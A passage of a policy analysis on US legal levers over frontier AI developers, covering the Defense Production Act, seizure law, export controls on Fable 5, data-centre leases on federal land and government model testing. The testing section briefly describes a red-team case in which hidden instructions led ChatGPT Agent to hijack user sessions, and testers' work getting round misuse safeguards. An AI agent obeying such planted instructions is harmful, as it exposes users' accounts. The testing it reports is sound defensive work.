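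Title VII lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Officials can learn from a report about the weights that a model exists and how the company guards it, but they can't run the model from the report. Demanding the weights themselves would stretch a power meant for finding out what industry can produce.

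Title VII also allows competitors to make "voluntary agreements" that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, if the government supervises them. President Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. AI developers could use such an agreement to share methods for guarding model weights, or perhaps to plan a joint project. The title also provides for a reserve of industry executives who can serve in government, but their service is voluntary too.

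In early December 2026 the act was in force but due to expire on December 11, the same day as the stopgap spending law. Section 2004 of that law (Congressional Record, 2026) had moved the act's expiry date from September 30. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, sometimes late, most recently in autumn 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones.

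A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it sounds because the president declares national emergencies.

### Seizing a company, and paying for it

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills without approval from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government admitted that it had not followed its procedure, which it considered too slow.

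Lawyers today mostly use Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. A developer resisting seizure now could add that Congress let Title II expire. The government could answer that letting a law lapse in 1953 is weak evidence of Congress's views on AI, but it would still need to find legal authority for the seizure.

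One old seizure law remains, 50 U.S.C. 3816, which dates from the 1948 draft act. It lets the president take over a plant, mine or other facility if its owner refuses a priority order for certain military or nuclear supplies. Congress must have approved the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. The law covers "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that a file of model weights is either. The president could more plausibly use it to take over a chip factory. A data centre would be a facility in the ordinary sense, but the government would have to name the article it produces.

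If the government lawfully took a developer's property, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation", usually the market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), it held that the owner of an Omaha laundry that the Army took over during the Second World War should also be paid for the customers it had lost. A leading AI company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it in secrets and customers, so seizing one would cost more than any research budget discussed so far.

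Taking only a copy of the weights would be cheaper, because the company could still sell access using its own copy. A court would have to estimate how much the copying had reduced the weights' value as a secret. The loss might be small if the copy stayed on a classified network, and very large if the government gave it to competitors. Owners usually sue for compensation afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, so a dispute about the amount would not necessarily delay the taking.

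### Patents, copyrights and people

The government has much more freedom to use patented inventions. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, an agency or its contractor can use any of them without the owner's permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. For example, Google has a patent on the transformer, but DOE could train a transformer at Argonne without a licence, and Google could not get an injunction to stop it.

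Section 1498 also covers copyrights, so it would protect an agency that copied a company's published code, but it would not make the company hand over anything it had kept secret. Developers guard their best methods as trade secrets, which the law does not cover, and it is unclear whether model weights can be copyrighted, since a computer produces them. The law therefore helps an agency use methods it already knows, but in frontier AI the difficulty is usually learning the methods.

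A company's employees are the hardest asset for the government to take. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and Title I of the Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts from its priority power. Engineers can therefore resign even if the government requires their company to perform a contract.

The main exception is military service. The Supreme Court has upheld the draft, and Congress could in principle authorize one for people with particular skills. This would take a new law, because the president's general power to draft people expired in 1973. A draft would also be poorly suited to staffing a laboratory, since many of the researchers are foreign citizens who could leave the country, and an unwilling researcher can do poor work without anyone being able to prove it.

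### Whether secrecy law could reach AI

Some laws let the government keep private research secret without taking it over. An executive order on classification generally does not, because it covers only information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. More than 6,000 are in effect, and inventors can claim compensation for losses. The act could easily cover an application for a new training method, but a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and it probably wouldn't apply for patents on its most valuable methods anyway.

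The Atomic Energy Act applies even if no one has filed an application. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, as DOE reads the Act, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

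The government tested this idea in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication. The magazine appealed, but a newspaper then published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional. The ruling is weak support for a born-secret law on any subject, and few subjects would favour the government's case more than the hydrogen bomb did.

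The Atomic Energy Act could affect AI in a few narrow cases. If a model could give users a working nuclear weapon design, DOE could argue that the answer was Restricted Data, and perhaps that the model's weights contained it. The act would not cover a general improvement in training methods, because that is not data about nuclear weapons or materials.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would be much harder to write. Nuclear weapon design was a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while research on training methods overlaps with ordinary software and statistics, and people in many countries publish it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a ban on publishing AI code would face a serious challenge. Even a valid secrecy law would only stop researchers from sharing their work,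 and Congress would have to separately require them to give it to an agency.

### The order that cut off Fable 5

The government used export controls for its most forceful action against an AI model in 2026. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer rather than try to separate users by nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

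The letter cited national security authorities, and Anthropic's statement does not name a statute. The likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, since it is the Commerce Department's main export-control law. The Act lets the department require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive technology abroad. Showing the technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export".

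The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the normal rules on public notice and from the usual form of court review. This fits Leicht's view that officials had a domestic cybersecurity concern and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Anthropic might have had an argument in court, since its customers use the models remotely and never receive the weights. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software on someone else's server does not by itself export the software.

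Officials feared users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began to get Fable 5 back on July 1, 19 days after the order. Bove calls the result a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

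In one evening the government stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it won concessions in under three weeks. It did not obtain Anthropic's model weights or direct any of its research, and export law would not have allowed it to do either. But a longer order could damage a company's research by denying its foreign staff access to its models.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The government could try to influence a developer by owning part of it. In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing stakes in the leading AI companies, and spoke of giving "pieces" of them to the public. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the White House had been talking to Sam Altman about the idea for more than a year. The details were still changing, but OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that might pay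 dividends to American households.

In the same week, Senator Sanders proposed that a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, hold the half share he wants the public to own. Trump said the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics.

A company can give its shares away if its board and investors agree, although Congress would probably have to set up the fund and authorise the dividends. Sanders's plan, by contrast, would need a statute that overrode the owners' objections. If Congress took half the shares outright, it would owe compensation. It could instead design the transfer as a tax that companies pay in shares, but such a tax has little precedent and the owners would challenge it.

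Agencies have also acquired shares in exchange for funding. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares, reportedly including 1 percent of GlobalFoundries. An agency would need a specific law to buy a whole developer and run it as a government laboratory, because 31 U.S.C. 9102 requires one before an agency acquires a corporation to act as an agency.

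A small stake in an AI company would not entitle officials to see its model weights. Even half of OpenAI's shares might not give the government control, because the company gave a nonprofit foundation the right to appoint its directors when it restructured in 2025.

### An example: one company's weights and its staff

Suppose DOE wants to run a leading company's newest model on its own computers at Los Alamos, retrain it for nuclear weapons work, and have 40 of the company's researchers help. The company refuses. The table shows what DOE would get under each power.

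| Power | The weights | The researchers' help |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | Access to the model as the company sells it; the weights only if a court reads the act broadly | The company must fill a valid order, but individuals can resign |
| Title III money | Only if the company agrees to share them | Only if the company and the researchers agree |
| Reporting (Title VII) | Information about them | Answers to questions |
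| Seizure by presidential order | Probably nothing, after *Youngstown* | Nothing |
| Seizure under a new law | Yes, with compensation | Nothing from anyone who leaves |
| Patent and copyright law (28 U.S.C. 1498) | No | No |
| Secrecy law | No; it can only limit who else learns about them | No; it may stop researchers from publishing |
| Export controls | No; they can cut off users | No; they can keep foreign staff from working on the model |
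| Minority shareholding | No | No |

DOE's lawyers would probably begin with a priority order for the ordinary product, which might be enough for scientists who only want to use the model. If DOE wanted to retrain the model, it would do best to ask Congress for a law authorising it to take a copy and setting out how to value that copy. Getting such a law could take months or years, and by then the company would probably have a better model.

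Even with the weights, DOE would lack the company's training data, software and working knowledge. If retraining went wrong, as the K2 Team's run did, DOE's engineers would have to fix a model they had not built. DOE could hire some of the company's researchers, who could use their general skills but would normally still owe the company confidentiality. To get the data, software and confidential knowledge, DOE would need the company's cooperation, and a company that has just lost a legal fight over its weights is unlikely to send its best people.

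## Leasing federal land for data centres

The US government owns large industrial sites that developers want, and many already have power lines, water and a fence. An agency that leases such a site to a data-centre company does no AI research itself, but it can influence the research by choosing who gets the land and what the tenant must do in return. Unlike a seizure or a priority order, a lease requires the company's consent, so the agency can't impose conditions that outweigh the site's value to the company.

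How involved the agency becomes depends largely on what it takes as rent. If it takes cash or backup electricity, it is just a landlord. If it takes computing power, it has to decide what to run. If it also helps decide what the tenant trains, it is doing joint development, even if the contract is still a lease.

### The Biden and Trump orders

President Biden made the most detailed plan for using leases in this way on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register, he told the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three sites to lease for a "frontier AI data center", one able to develop a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Companies competing for the sites would describe the training they planned to do there. They would aim to start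 building by January 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The order listed ten sets of lease terms, two of which dealt directly with dangers from the models. Tenants would have to follow federal standards for protecting everything on the site, including model weights. They would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to jointly research and evaluate the risks of models they developed, ran or stored there.

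These two terms were weaker than they sound. Biden did not say how strong the security had to be and left the Commerce Department to identify the standards. The evaluation agreement would have let the government study a model but not delay or block its release. The secretaries could also leave out a term they thought conflicted with national security or the public interest.

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including all ten sets of terms, on July 23, 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He replaced Biden's conditions with help for builders.

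| Subject | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tenants follow federal security standards | No requirement |
| Evaluation | Tenants sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Investors | Tenants report them; agencies can exclude some on security grounds | No requirement |
| Government use of models | Access for national security, at market rates or better | No requirement |
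| Electricity | New clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | No requirement; gas, coal and nuclear equipment can qualify for help |
| Costs | Tenants pay all of them, including market rent | No general rule; agencies look for loans, grants and tax incentives to offer |
| Spare computing power | Tenants plan to offer it to start-ups and small firms | No requirement |
| Environmental review | Dedicated staff and one broad review to save time | More exemptions from detailed review |

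Trump's order does not forbid Biden's lease terms, so an agency can still use them if the leasing statute allows it. No company appears to have leased a site while Biden's order was in force, and nobody knows whether developers would have accepted those terms.

### What the leasing laws allow

The military grants enhanced use leases under 10 U.S.C. 2667. Such a lease normally lasts no more than five years, and the military department can revoke it at any time (National Law Review, 2026). The department's secretary can agree to a longer term, or give up the right to revoke at will, after finding that this would promote national defence or serve the public interest. The department must normally award the lease by competition. The tenant pays at least the market rent, in cash or in kind. Under the statute, payment in kind can include services related to activities on the leased land, which would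 probably cover computing time at a data centre.

DOE relies on two other laws, according to the trade magazine POWER. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives it a general power to lease property. The Hall Amendment of 1993 covers land that DOE does not need at sites it is closing or reorganising. It limits leases to ten years but lets DOE include an option to renew for longer if that serves national security or the public interest. The amendment also lets DOE charge less than the market rent, so DOE has more freedom than the Army to subsidise a tenant.

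Neither leasing law gives an agency a research mission, so an agency that received chips as rent could use them only for work that another statute authorizes. The same limit applies to donated chips.

The company usually pays for everything and owns what it builds. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, NNSA sought a tenant to design, finance, own, operate and eventually dismantle the data centre and its power supply. The Army will not guarantee a tenant's debts or let its land serve as security for a loan, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). Under the Army's newest terms, before a tenant disturbs the ground, it must also post a bond or letter of credit for the cost of clearing the site.

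The company that leases the land may not be the one that trains the models. At Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio, DOE owns the federal land, SB Energy will own the data centres and OpenAI will rent them. DOE could therefore have a lease with the builder and no contract with the AI developer. Biden's order dealt with this by applying its main conditions to anyone who owned or operated the data centre.

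Leasing federal land is a federal action, so the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies. NEPA requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects before acting but does not forbid harmful projects. The Army requires a completed review before it signs a lease, and it may also have to consult other officials about historic sites and endangered species. Trump told agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which let them skip detailed study for types of action that normally have little environmental effect.

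### One signed lease and several negotiations

DOE named 16 possible sites in April 2025, including working laboratories and former uranium plants. In July it chose four to offer to companies first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River. By early December 2026, public records clearly showed only one signed data-centre lease, at Portsmouth. Portsmouth was on the list of 16, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, but not one of the four.

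The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the Portsmouth project in March 2026. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, planned a 10-gigawatt data centre and 10 gigawatts of new power generation, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The company also promised to help pay for cleaning up the site, according to DOE's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). By late April, an SB Energy project company had leased about 189 acres, according to a DOE environmental notice, *CX-270956* (2026).

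Most of the campus will probably be on private land next door, since SB Energy expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings outside DOE's property. The company's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice* to the federal Permitting Council put the data centres on about 2,700 private acres. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that the company's later securities filing describes 17 buildings with 8,024 megawatts of computing equipment in total, each building with its own lease to an OpenAI affiliate. That is an average of 472 megawatts per building, so two of them would roughly equal Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026.

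The company would pay no property tax on the federal land, which gave it a reason to prefer that land. But DOE is still removing radioactive contamination from the site and expects to continue into the 2030s. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, could not establish how much of the site was ready for building. A shortage of clean land may therefore explain the move better than any objection to DOE's terms.

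In July 2026, DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, another former uranium plant. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes more than $100 billion of private investment and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. The utility NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The companies said at the time that they still had to negotiate and sign the contracts.

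NNSA chose the contractor Amentum for Savannah River in the same month. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear power. NNSA (2026) stressed that it had chosen Amentum only for negotiations and had not awarded a lease.

DOE has pulled back at Oak Ridge, at least for now. In October 2025 it asked for proposals for two pieces of land there, one of them partly inside a national historical park on the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE received proposals but was turning them down by August 2026. A spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. Idaho has had even less public progress,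 and there was no sign of a signed lease there by early December.

The Army is also still negotiating. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The Army said the deal was "not yet final" but expected Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal 2027 and Dugway in fiscal 2029. TechRadar's *The US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' land* reported that Fort Bragg and Fort Hood were also close to confirmation. Both appeared again in a new request for proposals in November, which suggests the earlier plans had not produced leases.

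The November request covers nine bases and gives priority to electricity. Companies may propose a power plant with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. The tenant must be able to start supplying the base with power within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. This backup power counts as part of the rent. The first lease would last 25 years. The Army does not commit to buying electricity or computing power. It had not chosen any companies by early December, as proposals are due on January 18, 2027.

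| Site | Company | Planned size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as customer | About 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, mostly on private land | Lease signed for about 189 federal acres |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Company chosen; no public sign of a signed lease |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Company chosen; no public sign of a signed lease |
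| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two sites, 245 acres in all | DOE turned down proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not public | Offered in 2025; no public sign of a lease |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations announced in March |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations announced in March |
| Forts Bragg, Hood, McCoy and Rucker; Joint Base Lewis-McChord; Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele depots; Pine Bluff Arsenal | None | Depends on the proposals | Accepting proposals |

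More sites may follow elsewhere. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that 17 of the 35 developments are proposed campuses.

### What an agency could do with rent paid in chips

TechRadar reported that the Army would receive access to computing power in return for its land. No public document gives the Army's share of that computing power, but even a small percentage could matter.

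Suppose a campus has 1 gigawatt for computing equipment, and its operator gives the agency 5 percent of the computing capacity as rent. At about 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, the campus can power 500,000 chips, of which the agency can use 25,000. That is two and a half times as many as in DOE's planned Equinox machine and a quarter as many as in Solstice.

The agency's share performs 2.25 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at the speed assumed earlier for DOE's machines. It could train a model like the largest K2-Horizon model in about a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would take 51 days. The research programme behind such a run, including experiments, would take between 7 and 17 months.

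The answer changes if the 1 gigawatt supplies the whole site, including cooling. Paducah's planned 1.8 gigawatts would support a little over 1.2 gigawatts of computing. At that ratio, the agency in the example would get about 17,000 chips, and the run would take around 77 days.

The rent from one campus could give an agency enough computing power for a serious model, but the agency would still need methods, data and staff. The rent would not keep the agency at the frontier, since the tenant would have 19 times as much computing power on the same site.

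Five percent would also be far more than an ordinary rent for the land. At $4 per chip-hour, the agency's 25,000 chips would be worth about $880 million a year. If the campus covered 1,000 acres worth $50,000 each, a rent of 8 percent of the land's value would be $4 million a year, less than a two-hundredth as much. A developer would agree to 5 percent only if the federal site offered something much more valuable than land, such as an earlier connection to enough electricity. An earlier connection could be worth that much, because gaining a year's use of the other 95 percent would be worth as much as 19 years of the agency's share, before the cost of running the campus.

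It would be safer for the lease to give the agency a percentage of the site's computing power than a fixed number of chips, which would lose most of their value over 25 years as better ones appeared. The agency would also need chips it could use continuously, because time left over when the tenant's customers were not busy would be adequate for short simulations but poor for a two-month training run.

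An agency that receives computing power as rent could start a frontier AI programme that Congress never voted to fund. A year's use of the chips in the example is worth nearly twice the Senate committee's proposed ceiling for Genesis work. The agency could also use them for weather forecasts or fusion research and never train a general-purpose model. Congress could prevent an unauthorised frontier programme by requiring agencies to report computing power they receive as rent and to get approval before using it for large general-purpose training runs.

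The Army's first choice for the November sites is a physically isolated data centre built for Top Secret work, ahead of an ordinary commercial AI campus. If a developer trained or adapted a model there for military use, officials would probably help decide what the model should do. The Army could then be taking part in capabilities research, even though its lease covered only land, buildings and power.

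### Land, electricity and local consent

Supporters argue that data centres put neglected land back to use. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and the site still has power lines, water treatment and fibre connections. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent jobs there, and 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent jobs at Portsmouth. Both sites used a great deal of electricity and water for decades, so a data centre would change the area less than it would open farmland. That argument does not apply to the part of the Portsmouth campus that SB Energy plans to build on farmland.

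Electricity is the most widespread worry, because other customers may end up paying for new power plants and lines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to supply or buy the power they need and pay for the grid upgrades. More than 200 organisations had joined by late July, according to POWER, but the pledge is voluntary. A bill that passed a House committee 52–0 in July would require state regulators to consider making large data centres pay these costs. Biden had made full payment of these costs a lease term, which the federal agency leasing the land could have enforced without the pledge or the bill.

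A promise to pay for new power generation leaves other issues unresolved. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the contract between the two cooperatives that would supply the Paducah campus. In Ohio, the utility AEP is studying a high-voltage line for the Portsmouth project, and farmers have asked whether they could lose land to it, as O'Connell reports in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*.

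Local people have a say in only some parts of these projects. The Ohio Power Siting Board will hear testimony on December 10 about a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant for the Portsmouth campus, but it has no authority over the data centres. Pike County has more influence because SB Energy wants a tax exemption for its buildings. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) describes a non-binding outline under which the company would pay up to $1.5 billion in place of those taxes, plus up to $300 million upfront. At a meeting on November 24, residents questioned the plan for more than three and a half hours, raising concerns about contamination, illness, water and noise. The county's lawyer told them that "nothing has been decided".

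Federal land can weaken this kind of local bargaining. On some of the Army's nine sites, federal jurisdiction may limit what state and local governments can regulate. The National Law Review presents the lighter exposure to local land-use rules as an attraction for developers, but neighbours might object to it. The Army requires bidders to assess local opposition and explain how they would respond, but this requirement does not let residents block a project.

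The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe with 134 enrolled members, says the data centre proposed at Dugway could deplete or contaminate its only source of water. KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* reports that the tribe expects the project to use 500 megawatts and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. These figures come from an opponent of the project, and the Army had not yet carried out its environmental review. The Army's later request for the nine bases rules out drawing on aquifers and requires projects to be at least water-neutral. The same terms would be sensible in the Dugway lease.

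Opposition is also common nationally. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. The advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands has called for a pause on building them on public land. Around Oak Ridge, two counties have adopted two-year moratoriums that do not apply in the city itself.

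### Whether leases should carry safety conditions

A developer that trains models on federal land gets a public benefit, so the government can fairly ask for something in return. A lease is a relatively easy way to do this because the company agrees to the terms, which avoids most of the legal fights that an order under the Defense Production Act would start. The agency also does not need a new law if the terms fit its leasing powers.

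Conditions in a signed lease are also more durable than conditions in an executive order. Biden's order lasted about six months. If a company had signed a lease under it, Trump's revocation alone would not have cancelled the company's promises, although his officials could have agreed to drop them or chosen not to enforce them.

The best candidate for a lease condition is security, because it addresses the theft of model weights, which is the most convincing part of the argument that companies cannot win a race alone. The Army already requires cybersecurity standards, majority American ownership and checks for foreign influence. These terms protect the base, military information and the supply chain. The National Law Review's account of them does not mention a duty to let the government test models. Requiring protection for weights would extend the Army's existing terms.

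The main objection to lease conditions is that developers can go elsewhere. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 developers seemed wary of federal leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when comparable private sites were available. If the conditions outweigh the site's advantages, the government loses the tenant and the developer trains the same model on private land, free of those conditions. Conditions could also put a company on federal land at a disadvantage to a less careful competitor.

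Portsmouth shows how little a lease may cover even when a developer wants the site. A condition in DOE's lease would apply automatically only to the minority of buildings on federal land. OpenAI could train a model in a building across the boundary, with the same power supply and landlord, without any obligation to DOE. Biden's terms would have covered that model if OpenAI later ran or stored it on federal land, but the company could have avoided them by keeping the model elsewhere.

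Leases are also awkward to enforce. The obvious penalty for breaking one is to end it, but few officials would evict a company from a $100 billion campus over a late security audit. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* notes that no statute sets what DOE would owe a company if it took a site back. The agency may also have come to depend on its tenant for backup electricity, cleanup money or computing power. A lease that allowed officials to impose fines or suspend part of the work would give them penalties they might actually use.

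Some people object to lease conditions because they want data centres built as fast as possible, often to stay ahead of China. This is a reasonable objection to Biden's hourly clean-power rule, which could have delayed a site until new generation was ready. It is a much weaker objection to requirements to protect model weights, because building a data centre quickly gives little advantage if a rival can steal the models trained there.

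On balance, agencies should ask for security standards and evaluation agreements, and should be more willing to give up terms that have little to do with the models. The lease should bind whoever trains or runs a model on the site. It should refer to standards that the government can update, since nobody can write security rules now that will be adequate for the next 25 years. It should also cover the tenant's adjoining private buildings if the company will agree. A general law would still cover far more frontier training, since most of it happens on private land. But DOE has leases left to complete at Portsmouth and Paducah, and NNSA has one to negotiate at Savannah River, so both could ask for these terms before they sign.

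## How government involvement changes developers' safety practices

Lease conditions affect only developers that want federal land. The government has other ways to influence how developers look for dangers in their models, limit misuse, guard weights and decide when to release. It tests and buys models, shares secret information with developers, and decides when competitors may cooperate. Testing has produced the clearest improvements so far, while the clearest pressure to weaken safeguards has come from the Pentagon as a customer.

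### Testing by CAISI and UK AISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, examine new models before and after release. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would also suggest safety improvements. UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. The companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release.

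The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, and then attacked the released version. CAISI's testers found two security flaws that seemed harmless at first. The testers could take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites by combining the flaws with hidden instructions that the agent would follow. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

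UK AISI spent months trying to get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access and redesigned part of its defences after government testers found a method that defeated them on many kinds of harmful request.

These accounts come from the companies, so they don't show how often developers ignored good advice. Still, when a developer fixes a specific flaw that outside testers found, that is good evidence that such testers can make a product safer. The testers also depended on the developer's trust. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor, which a company would not normally show to outsiders.

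Other developers learn from a test only if someone publishes the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes how NIST never published its report on a 2024 testing exercise, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

### The June 2026 order on early access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second testing system. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the leading part in it. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, and it breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American communications. The order covers only cyber capabilities, meaning what a model can do to attack or defend computers, and works roughly as follows:

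1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests and set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA director makes the final decision.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their software before everyone else gets the model.

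The government promises to protect developers' intellectual property and confidential information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order allows the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called this cut a minor win for the technology industry, but noted a continuing fear that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

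Keeping the tests secret has a reasonable purpose. Published tests would show attackers what the NSA thinks AI can do, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on them. But with the tests secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order also has no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners, so a company refused early access has no rule to cite in challenging the refusal. The federation proposes that FFRDCs, the contractor-run research centres discussed earlier, assess the models and federal agencies make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted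 partners based on what the partners do.

Publishing the criteria would be an easy improvement. The proposed assessors are less independent than they look because they rely on the government for money, although, as the federation points out, they do not rely on developers. The NSA already sponsors one of the four assessors the federation names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The assessors could catch technical mistakes, but they would find it hard to resist a sponsor that wanted a particular answer.

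Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised the order for doing too little. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory tests that also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Some people accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position, which is a fair suspicion about any leading company. But the gap he describes is real, because a model could be very dangerous in biology without reaching a cyber threshold.

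The system may already be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what was wrong with them. If he is right, the government can delay a release, but outsiders cannot tell whether the delays made any model safer. The government also cut off Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, which probably made the NSA's requests harder for developers to refuse.

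### The Pentagon as a customer

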